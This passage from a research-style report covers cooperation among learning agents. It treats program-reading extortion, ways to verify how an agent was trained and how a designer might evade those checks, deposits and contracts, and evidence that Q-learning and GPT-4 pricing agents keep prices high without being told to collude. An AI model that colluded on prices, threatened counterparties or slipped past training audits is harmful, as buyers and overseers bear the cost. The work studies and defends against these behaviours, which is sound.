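One objection is that a designer can also use transparency to make threats. Suppose designer 1 submits a program that cooperates two thirds of the time with any program that always cooperates with it, and defects against every other program. With payoffs of 1 each for mutual cooperation and 0 each for mutual defection, designer 2 gets $\tfrac13$ if its program always cooperates and at most 0 otherwise. Designer 1 gets $\tfrac43$ if designer 2 gives in, more than the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation. This is extortion again, but now it only requires the other designer to read the program, and no longer depends on the other agent learning slowly.

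This unequal outcome can be an equilibrium even when agents see only a single number. So can every other outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. In some games, these include outcomes much worse for one or both players than the base game's equilibrium. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, because neither player gains by changing its program when the other's always defects.

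In Duclaux and colleagues' simulations with full transparency and their main library, every population reached full cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium. This is some reassurance about defection. But each program always takes one definite action against a given partner, so none could demand an uneven split like the one above.

A similarity measure gives more protection against bullies. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that in certain symmetric games, including the prisoner's dilemma, the best equilibria give both players the same payoff. The proof requires a measure that treats the players alike, rates copies as most similar and reveals little when policies differ a lot. A designer who was getting less than the other could then do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy. This argument does not apply to asymmetric games, such as the earlier choice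 between projects X and Y.

Even designers who oppose exploitation can punish each other. One strategy in Glass's tournament does not share with unconditional cooperators, because such cooperators support exploiters. Another does not share with any strategy that would take from an unconditional cooperator. Both are meant to protect cooperation, but each takes everything from the other. Designers therefore need to agree on a standard, such as a welfare function, before they write their conditions.

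A designer can also make bullying less attractive by giving in only some of the time. If designer 2 accepts the unequal demand above with probability 0.7 and otherwise defects, designer 1 expects $0.7\times\tfrac43\approx0.93$ from making it, less than the 1 it would get from equal cooperation. If designer 1 makes the demand anyway, designer 2 still expects about 0.23, rather than the 0 it would get by always defecting. But this deters designer 1 only if it knows designer 2's policy before choosing a design. Once designer 1 has committed to its demand, designer 2's best response is to give in every time, so each designer has an incentive to commit to a demand first, as when they choose welfare functions.

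## Proving which training was carried out

A designer whose training depends on the other side's training needs evidence of three things:

1. The other designer ran the agreed code, with the agreed reward and the agreed data or training partners.
2. The agent that makes the moves came out of that training.
3. The other designer will not retrain or replace the agent later, beyond the learning that the agreed algorithm itself performs.

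Someone also has to read the code, because evidence that a program ran doesn't show that the program is cooperative.

### Re-running parts of the training

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that a developer give a checker a *training transcript*, which contains the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, or copies of the model's weights saved during training. The checker can start from one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next and compare the resulting weights with the saved ones. Repeating everything would take as much computation as the original training, so the checker repeats only a few segments and checks the rest with tests that need less computation.

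The main cheap test relies on the tendency of language models to overfit briefly to whatever they have just trained on. For a piece of data $d$ and weights $W$, the checker calculates

$$M(d,W)=\text{average loss on held-out data}-\text{loss on } d.$$

If the transcript is true, this value jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trained on $d$. In experiments with GPT-2, testing 1% of the data was enough to tell complete segments from ones where the developer had skipped 5%.

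The developer must also derive the order of the training data from a *hash* of the dataset, a short fingerprint that changes completely if any bit of the data changes. If the developer reported a false dataset, its hash would give a different order, and the checkpoints would not fit that order.

These tests can miss small amounts of undeclared data, since a checker can test only for data it knows about. They also don't cover reinforcement learning, where an agent produces its data by playing and nobody can fix the order of that data in advance. Most agents in this report learn this way. A checker could still repeat segments of their training if the transcript included the simulator, the training partners and every random seed, but the demonstrations described here used fixed datasets. Some early transcript schemes proved unreliable.

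An agent can be selfish even if its training transcript is true. Because training is random, a designer could carry out the agreed training several times and deploy an agent that turned out selfish. Choi and colleagues let the developer choose a random number for each run, which makes this possible. The designers could prevent it by combining random numbers from both sides after the trainer has fixed the code and data.

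### Exact replay

When Choi and colleagues re-run training, the new weights match the originals only approximately, so a small dishonest change can be mistaken for noise. The noise comes from rounding. If a computer keeps three digits, $(100+0.4)+0.4$ gives 100, because each 0.4 disappears in rounding, while $100+(0.4+0.4)$ gives 101. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, so the same training code produces slightly different weights.

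Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a language model with the order of every addition fixed and the random draws identical on all machines. They published its data, its code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and compare the result bit for bit. Repeating the whole run would take one person too long, so they plan for many people to check different steps. Rival designers may not want to publish this much. *ReplayAudit* (2026) applies exact replay to outsourced fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and reproduced all 2,100 tested steps with no differences.

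In *Verde* (2025), several trainers run the same job, and a referee settles any disagreement by having them repeat small segments. This works as long as one trainer is honest, but it at least doubles the total computation.

Replaying random steps catches widespread cheating quickly but will probably miss an isolated change. If a designer altered 1% of the steps, replaying 30 random steps finds an altered one with probability $1-0.99^{30}\approx 0.26$, and replaying 300 finds one with probability 0.95. If the designer altered only a single step out of 18,000, replaying 300 finds it with probability less than 0.02.

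In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) combine random replay with a fingerprint of the weights at every step, which makes it hard to change a few weights between steps unnoticed. A checker can then confirm both that the training included particular data and that it left out other data. Confirming what was left out matters to designers because an agent could learn to exploit the other side's agent through undeclared practice against a copy of it. The fast version of the method assumes that the trainer cannot forge a small program that runs on the trainer's own machine and signs the record.

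### Cryptographic proofs of training

A designer who doesn't want a rival to see the data or weights can use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a computation followed stated rules without revealing its private inputs. The designer first publishes a *commitment*, a fingerprint that fixes the weights and data without disclosing them. They then write the training step as a set of equations and prove that they know intermediate values that satisfy all of them.

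Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that checking such a proof takes seconds at most, but producing it is slow because the proof must account for every intermediate value. The largest training examples in their review use low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Proving one step takes between two and four minutes. At the slowest reported speed, 249 seconds a step, proving 10,000 steps would take 29 days on one graphics processor.

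Proofs are much faster for small networks. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes a system that proves an update of a 10-million-parameter network in under a second. Proving time is therefore a serious obstacle for language models but probably not for the small networks in most experiments on learning in games. With reinforcement learning, however, the proof would also have to cover the games that produced the data, including the partners' moves.

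### Attested hardware

Attested hardware takes much less computation but requires trusting the chip's manufacturer. The chip runs a program in a protected area that the machine's operator cannot read or alter through software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the chip signs a measurement of the software it loaded, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. If that software contained the training code and reward function, and signed hashes of the data it read and the weights it produced, the signatures could link an agent to its whole training.

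*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that manufacturers have kept the cost low partly by giving up resistance to physical attacks. This is a serious weakness when the designer under suspicion owns the machine, so the designers might prefer a data centre that both trust. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), NVIDIA's H100 graphics processor also leaves its memory and the links between processors unencrypted, which the later B100 corrects. Designers without suitable chips could use a small protected processor to spot-check the work of an unprotected one, as *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes for privacy-preserving training.

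### From the trained agent to the deployed one

To link the deployed agent to its training, a designer can publish a hash of the final weights and use attested hardware to confirm that the agent runs on those weights. The protected program should also sign the agent's moves. Otherwise, the designer could run the approved agent but send another agent's moves. A cryptographic proof of each output would provide the same link without trusted hardware. Xia and colleagues cite a vendor's report of proving 53 tokens (word fragments) per second for a model with 31 billion parameters.

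A learning agent's weights are supposed to change, so checking them against a fixed hash would flag even the agreed learning as a breach. Attestation should instead cover the program that updates the weights. The other side would then have close to perfect policy monitoring and would not need to infer defection from play.

A record of past training cannot show what a designer will do later, so the other side has to check again. A complete attestation took about 1.2 seconds in *EnclaveX* (2026), which is fast enough to require one before every match. A designer could still withdraw the agreed agent, but the other side would find out before the next match.

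A third party can inspect what the designers won't show each other. Choi and colleagues assume a trusted third party and suggest an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, warn that such a third party may take bribes, because no single agent has the evidence to expose a false report. Their examples include LOLA and COLA, where an agent needs its partner's true learning parameters.

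Behavioural tests examine the finished agent instead of its training. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to the model's weights before an auditor chooses the test data, so the developer can't adapt the model to the test. The developer then proves the model's score without revealing the weights. For a game-playing agent, the test data could be histories of play, and the score could be how often the agent cooperates after them. But the test covers only the histories the auditor chose and the agent's weights at the time.

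The methods differ greatly in cost and in the size of the models they have handled:

| Method | Largest model (parameters) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation tests (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion | 1.3% of training compute, plus any re-running |
| Fingerprints and random replay (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion | up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Exact replay of fine-tuning (*ReplayAudit*) | 14 billion | steps 9–13% slower |
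| Exact replay on different hardware (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.6 billion | about 60% overhead for a 1-billion-parameter model in *Verde* |
| Proof of low-rank fine-tuning (Xia and colleagues) | 13 billion | about 1,000 times the time of the step itself |
| Proof of a test score (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations on 512 tokens |
| Attested hardware (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*) | 70 billion, running a finished model | near zero, or up to 7% for an 8-billion-parameter model |

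### Deposits

If the available proof is incomplete, the designers can each pay a deposit that they lose when a check finds a breach. Suppose a breach gains $g$ and the checks detect it with probability $d$. With a deposit of $D$, a breach is worth $g-dD$ on average, so it doesn't pay if

$$D>\frac{g}{d}.$$

In Piche and colleagues' bargaining game, a designer gains at most 10 points per round by breaking a promise to train on the sum of rewards. Over 1,000 rounds, the gain $g$ is 10,000 if each point is worth one unit of money. Suppose the designer can make the agent selfish by altering 1% of the training steps. If the checker replays 30 steps, the chance $d$ of catching this is 0.26, and the deposit must exceed about 38,000. Replaying 300 steps lowers the minimum deposit to about 10,500.

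False alarms increase the deposit required. If a check wrongly finds a breach by an honest designer with probability $f$, the deposit must exceed $g/(d-f)$. With $d=0.26$ and $f=0.06$, this threshold is 50,000, and an honest designer who deposits that amount expects to lose 3,000. The agreement is still worthwhile here because cooperation earns each designer 22,400 more than mutual selfishness. Exact replay largely avoids this cost because honest steps match bit for bit.

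A deposit that deters a breach may not compensate the victim, who would lose 32,400 over the same 1,000 rounds. Giving the victim the forfeited money would help, but it would also reward false accusations.

A *smart contract*, which is a program on a blockchain, can hold the deposits and pay them out automatically. It can check a cryptographic proof but otherwise depends on someone to report a breach truthfully. Sun and colleagues observe that most deployed systems monitor behaviour and penalise breaches because proofs are too costly. They warn that penalties fail when a rare opportunity makes a breach extremely profitable, and mention a loss of $20 million. The $g$ in the formula should therefore be the largest gain a designer might foresee, which can make the deposit unaffordable.

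### Contracts between learners

Designers can avoid having to prove how they trained their agents by attaching payments to what the agents do. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let one agent propose a contract that transfers reward between agents depending on their actions. It takes effect only if every agent accepts. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of −1, −2, 0 and −3, they consider a contract under which a defector pays a cooperator 1.5:

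| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **A defects** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Each agent now gets 0.5 more by cooperating, whatever the other does. Any payment above 1, the gain from defecting, would make cooperating the better choice. This is the deposit rule with $d=1$, since both agents' moves are visible.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents can observe the whole game and choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every equilibrium without empty threats gives the highest total reward. Contracts can therefore rule out mutual defection, which remains an equilibrium when designers submit programs that read each other. But the agent that proposes the contract takes all the gains. In this prisoner's dilemma, the best total is −2 and the other agent can get −2 by rejecting the contract, so the proposer gets 0 and the other agent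 gets −2. Limiting the size of payments would make the split fairer but could lower the total. The guarantee also fails if more than one agent can propose a contract.

The experiments on contracts covered five games with two, four and eight agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the highest possible total at all three sizes. Agents trained separately did not, and neither did agents that could reward each other but not make binding agreements. In another game, an ambulance loses 100 points for every step it spends behind cars that lose only 1 point per step. The cars would never agree to give way for nothing, but the ambulance can compensate them.

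Standard reinforcement learning had trouble finding good contracts in larger games such as the river-cleaning game Cleanup. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore had agents first practise under random contracts and then learn which ones to propose and accept. In the three larger games, this method matched or beat a single controller trained to maximise the total reward, except in the two-agent version of an apple-harvesting game, where the agents had little reason to conflict.

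The agents could not break their contracts because the environment changed their rewards directly. Separate designers would need someone to collect the payments, perhaps from a deposit. The researchers also designed the possible contracts by hand, which requires knowing in advance which actions matter. One example is a payment for each piece of waste removed.

### Committing to actions

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, use binding agreements without payments. In their *Markov commitment games*, every step has three stages:

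1. Each agent proposes an action for itself.
2. The agents see all the proposals, and each decides whether to commit to the joint plan.
3. If all commit, the environment carries out the plan. Otherwise, each agent acts as it likes.

An agent risks nothing by proposing to cooperate, since it can refuse to commit if another agent proposes to defect. Each agent learns to maximise its own reward, and its gradient includes the effect of its proposals on the other agents' decisions to commit.

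In the same prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation, for a total of −2 per round. They defected when there was no agreement, so a partner that always proposed defection could not exploit them. Independently trained agents learned to defect, and so did agents using Christoffersen and colleagues' method, although that method's original results had been different. Zhu and colleagues attribute the method's failure to the lack of a hand-designed set of contracts. The original experiments had limited each contract to one number, the amount an agent pays for defecting.

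In another game, an agent can give up 1 so that the other gains 2, but they can't both gain in the same round, so no single-round agreement helps both. When Zhu and colleagues allowed commitments over several rounds, the agents learned to take turns, which gains each an average of 0.5 per round. In a game where agents contribute to a shared pool, groups of two, three, five and ten all agreed on a joint plan more than 99% of the time. Their training penalized proposals that would leave any agent worse off.

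Such agreements can't replace payments when the best plan makes one agent worse off, as it does the cars in front of the ambulance. They also need something to enforce the agreed actions. The environment enforces them in the experiments, but separate designers would need attested hardware or a trusted intermediary that submits both agents' moves.

### Comparing four mechanisms

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested how well language models use four mechanisms that can sustain cooperation in theory. They told six models, released in 2024 and 2025, to maximise their own points in the prisoner's dilemma and three other social dilemmas. The mechanisms were:

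- **Repetition:** The same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** Players change partners each round and see the new partner's recent record. In one version they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** Players can let a mediator move for them. The mediator follows a published plan that depends on who has delegated.
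- **Contracts:** Players can agree on payments that depend on their actions.

For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a design and the models voted on which to use. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total. The following scores run from 0, if everyone defects, to 1, if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which users switch to models that earn more:

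| Mechanism | All models equally common | After switching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts initially did better than mediation partly because the two weakest models often failed to delegate to a good mediator. Reputation did worst, and extra information about earlier partners lowered the score further. The models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

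The switching simulation favours cooperation because models that use a mechanism badly become rare. A designer can't count on this in a first encounter, because the partner may be one of those models. Tewolde and colleagues enforced every mediator's plan and every contract perfectly, so the scores for mediators and contracts don't account for the effort of checking and collecting payment. Repetition needs no enforcement, and its score came within 0.01 of theirs once the models that used it badly had become rare.

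## Pricing software, where cooperation between learners harms customers

When two shops stop undercutting each other, they escape a prisoner's dilemma, but their customers pay higher prices. Firms already choose pricing algorithms that adapt to each other. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, cite a survey of best-selling Amazon items in which more than a third of vendors had automated their pricing by 2015. They wanted to know whether such programs could learn *tacit collusion*, in which sellers keep prices high by punishing price cuts, without communicating.

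### How two Q-learning sellers keep prices high

Their sellers used *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each seller keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run profit from charging price $a$ in situation $s$. Here the situation is the pair of prices that the sellers charged in the last period. After earning a profit $\pi$ and arriving in a new situation $s'$, the seller updates one cell of the table:

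$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\delta$ the discount factor, set to 0.95. The seller usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random, and these experiments become rarer over time. With 15 possible prices, the table has $15\times15\times15=3{,}375$ cells.

Each unit cost 1 to make, and buyers could choose either product or neither. Calvano and colleagues' demand formula gives the following profits per potential buyer:

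| Prices | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 (competitive) | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Both charge 1.54 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both charge 1.60 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Both charge 1.78 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Seller 1 charges 1.60, seller 2 charges 1.78 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Both charge 1.92 (monopoly) | 0.34 | 0.34 |

If both sellers charge 1.78, seller 1 can earn an extra 0.04 by cutting its price to 1.60. But suppose seller 2's table sets its price at about 1.54 after such a cut. Seller 1 then earns only about 0.25 in the next period, 0.07 less than if it had kept its price at 1.78. The last term of the update carries this loss back into seller 1's estimate for the cut, which falls below its estimate for 1.78. Seller 2's table works the same way, so neither seller cuts its price.

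Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of learning settings. On a scale where competitive profit is 0 and monopoly profit is 1, the sellers' average profit was between 0.7 and 0.9. In the setting they examined most closely, the average was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

They then forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. The other seller cut its own price in response, and prices climbed back to their old level, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the cut lowered the total discounted profit of the seller that made it.

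These sellers are naive learners, yet they learned to cooperate. No general theorem predicts when Q-learners will cooperate. With typical settings, a session took about 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years if prices change every hour or about 19 months if they change every minute, although prices began to rise much earlier.

### Learned punishment or incomplete learning

Sellers may keep prices high because they haven't discovered that undercutting pays, so high prices alone don't show that they have learned to punish it. Suppose two identical programs always experiment at the same moment. When both cut their price from 1.78 to 1.60, each one's profit falls from 0.32 to 0.27, and neither learns that it could earn 0.36 by cutting alone. Prices then stay high because of a mistake that a better algorithm could exploit.

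Researchers have three main ways to tell the two explanations apart:

- **Make punishment impossible.** A seller without memory cannot react to a price cut, and one that ignores the future has no reason to fear a reaction. Calvano and colleagues' sellers priced close to the competitive level when they had no memory. With a discount factor of 0.35, their profit gain fell to 0.16, of which up to 0.12 could come from rounding to the nearest available price.
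- **Force a price cut.** If the rival doesn't respond, or if the cut turns out to be profitable, punishment is not what keeps prices high.
- **Calculate the best response.** In about half of the sessions, both sellers were already responding to each other as well as possible. On average, a seller gave up only 0.2% of its profit by not doing so.

*Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) criticizes the second test. It repeated the training and suggests that the programs may have learned only to return to their usual price after a simple shock. Calvano and colleagues' results for small price cuts are evidence against this reading. After a small forced cut, both sellers first lowered their prices below the forced price, which punishment would explain but a simple return to the usual price would not. *Beyond Human Intervention* also finds that the programs are easy to fool, so a firm that used one without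 close supervision would run a significant risk.

Another dispute is about how the sellers learn. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes let sellers use basic economic reasoning to also update their estimates for prices they had not charged. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that this makes learning much faster but typically leads to competitive prices. *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, a reply by Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, maintains that sellers that update only their estimate for the price they charged do learn real collusion, provided they experiment at random and not mechanically. *Algorithmic collusion*, by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), accepts that some learners reach high prices even where collusion is impossible, and traces the difference to how and how much they experiment.

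So punishment explains the 2020 results well, but other pricing programs may not learn to punish. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, cites work in which Q-learners that kept exploring enough did not collude. It also finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence compares prices before and after firms adopt a pricing algorithm, so it doesn't depend on knowing which algorithm they use. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Because stations don't announce that they have adopted it, Assad and colleagues looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and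 to the weather. Clark and Ershov (2023), summarising their study in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, explain that a station counted as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

Adopters might have raised their margins anyway, for example because they had better managers. To separate out the effect of the software, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. The published results show a sharp contrast:

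| Local market | Effect of adoption on margins |
|---|---|
| One station | no increase |
| Two or three stations, only some adopt | no increase |
| Two or three stations, all adopt | increase |

The pattern suggests that the software raised margins by weakening competition, and that this happens only when competing stations both use it. If it raised margins only by predicting demand better, a station without competitors should have benefited too. Clark and Ershov estimate that margins rose roughly 15% for adopters overall and almost 40% in small markets where every station adopted. MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), the announcement of a later talk by Ershov, gives 30% for those markets, so the exact figure is less certain than the finding that margins rose more there.

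In markets where every station had adopted pricing software, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. Immediate matching removes most of the gain from undercutting. An earlier draft of the study by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) also found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a two-station market had adopted the software, as one would expect if the programs had to learn. But the data don't show which software the stations used, or whether competitors bought it from the same supplier.

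Evidence from other countries is weaker. In Sweden, Friberg's *Pricing Algorithms* (2025) found only a handful of stations using AI, and their margins were somewhat lower on average. Simpler rule-based programs were common, and they also reacted to price cuts faster than people did.

### High prices without threats

Two well-designed algorithms can also keep prices high without punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) considers a seller that uses a no-regret algorithm and a second seller that chooses its prices knowing this. The second seller need not react to anything the first one does.

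Suppose two sellers have no production costs, and a buyer who will pay up to 1 buys from the cheaper one. In each round, seller 2 charges either 1 or 0.50 with equal probability. Seller 1 would earn 0.49 per round by charging 0.49 and always making the sale, but it averages 0.495 by charging 0.99 and making the sale half the time. Its algorithm therefore learns to charge 0.99. Seller 2 makes the sale at 0.50 the other half of the time, averaging 0.25 per round. The buyer pays about 0.75 on average, although competition would bring the price close to zero.

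Seller 2 can do better by spreading its prices over more levels. With the best spread, each seller earns about 0.37 and the buyer pays about 0.74. This matches the share of the monopoly price that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues find numerically, but their proofs guarantee only a smaller share.

If seller 1's algorithm has no swap regret, it forms an equilibrium between the two firms when paired with some fixed distribution of prices for seller 2. Seller 1 is already responding as well as it can to prices that never react to it, and seller 2 cannot earn more against such a learner. When two common no-regret algorithms face each other in this market, they reach the competitive price. But that pair is not an equilibrium, because either firm could earn more by switching to a fixed distribution of high and low prices.

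### Would firms choose high-price algorithms?

Firms that are free to choose their pricing algorithm may not choose Q-learning. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* describes an argument by den Boer and colleagues that rational firms will pick something else if a rival can exploit a Q-learner while it is still training. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* found only slightly raised prices in equilibrium. It also found that the settings with the highest joint profits are all asymmetric, so two firms would have to coordinate on who uses which settings. The paper therefore distinguishes algorithms designed by competitors from algorithms designed by allies.

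Other models are less reassuring. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) treats an algorithm as a temporary commitment, because firms change their software less often than the software changes prices. In its model, both sellers earn more than they would under competition. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, firms choose among pretrained policies. When the firms have equal costs, at least one equilibrium has collusive prices, whether the policies come from Q-learning, from a simpler trial-and-error method, or from language models.

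These results differ largely because the firms have different options. Competition mostly persists when firms choose only the settings of a learner that starts from scratch, but when they can deploy a trained policy or commit to a pricing rule, high prices can be an equilibrium, though not necessarily the only one.

### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of periods of practice to reach prices above the competitive level. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes an experiment in which Fish and colleagues placed GPT-4 agents in Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 periods and told them to maximise long-run profit. The agents reached such prices without any instruction to collude.

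The wording of the prompt affects the prices that agents set. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found that one of Fish and colleagues' two prompts again produced significantly higher prices than the other, though these prices were further from the monopoly level than GPT-4's. Garra then tried three remedies. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Deducting expected damages from the sellers' profits brought prices close to that level, and adding a new competitor that entered at random lowered them most.

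*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found a much stronger effect from instructions alone. When the prompt told the agents to avoid collusion, prices fell to between 1.03 and 1.05 dollars, close to cost and below the competitive equilibrium. The two studies used different models and markets, so a firm can't assume that such an instruction will work with its own model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* also mentions work in which a prohibition in the prompt failed but an enforcement mechanism succeeded.

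Using different models for different sellers may not protect buyers from collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that differences between sellers generally weakened collusion, but a difference in model size could strengthen it because the smaller model followed the larger one's price. *Who Leads and Who Collects* reports that mixing models does not reliably disrupt collusion.

### What the law covers

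Competition law mostly targets agreements. Oliveira Neto (2026), in *Premium, Regular, or Collusive?*, explains that under US law, competitors whose algorithms independently arrive at similar prices are not breaking the law unless they have agreed on something. Calvano and colleagues' sellers would therefore probably escape liability. But it is already illegal for competitors to agree to use a price-raising algorithm, and two sellers who exchanged conditional promises to train cooperative agents would be doing that.

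Recent cases concern an intermediate situation, in which competitors use the same supplier. In July 2026 a US appeals court considered a claim by guests of Atlantic City casino hotels. The guests allege that the hotels fed private data on prices and occupancy into a shared program and followed its recommendations about 90% of the time (何, 2026, *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷*). The court found the claim plausible but held that using an algorithm is not in itself anticompetitive.

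According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), the US Justice Department advises firms to know what data go into a pricing tool and where its outputs go. The department has also reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in its case against RealPage, which supplies rent-setting software. California's amended competition law took effect in January 2026, and ArentFox Schiff's *California’s New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit* describes a claim under it against petrol stations that allegedly delegated pricing to a common algorithm.

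Brazil can act without proving an agreement, because its law also forbids influencing competitors to behave uniformly. Its competition authority investigated Aprix, which used a brochure explaining the prisoner's dilemma to sell pricing software to petrol stations. Under a settlement of April 2026, Aprix must keep its clients' data separate, let them ignore its recommendations, and notify the authority when its clients reach 20% of a local market. Oliveira Neto points out that the settlement did not require Aprix to redesign the algorithm.

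Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could also test algorithms in simulated markets and flag those that punish price cuts. This test would flag Calvano and colleagues' sellers but miss seller 2 in the example without threats, because seller 2 never reacts to anything. A check for regret would flag seller 2. It earns 0.25 per round, but since its rival charges 0.99, it seems in hindsight that seller 2 could have earned 0.98 in every round. An authority would have to check both sellers, because seller 1 passes the regret check.

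### Counting the people outside the agreement

A designer can apply a simple test before pursuing cooperation: who is affected but has no say in the agreement, and what does it cost them? In Calvano and colleagues' market, the buyers are outside. The standard measure of buyers' benefit for this kind of demand gives the following results per potential buyer:

| | Both charge 1.47 | Both charge 1.78 | Change |
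|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers' combined profit | 0.446 | 0.646 | +0.200 |
| Buyers' benefit | 0.715 | 0.440 | −0.275 |
| Total | 1.161 | 1.086 | −0.075 |

The higher price ranks first under a welfare function that counts only the two sellers, but last under one that also counts the buyers, who lose about 1.37 for every 1 the sellers gain.

A designer cannot always detect harm to outsiders by adding up everyone's payoffs. In the example without threats, the buyer purchases one unit at any price up to 1, so a higher price within that range moves money from the buyer to the sellers and leaves the total unchanged. The designer therefore has to measure the outsiders' loss separately, against what they would get if the agents competed.

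That loss can be hard to notice when many people share it. Brazil's competition authority estimated that petrol cost two to three centavos more per litre at stations using Aprix, an increase of less than 1%, and cautioned that the software might not be the cause. A driver filling a 50-litre tank would pay at most 1.50 reais more, but Aprix was monitoring more than 20,000 stations by 2022.
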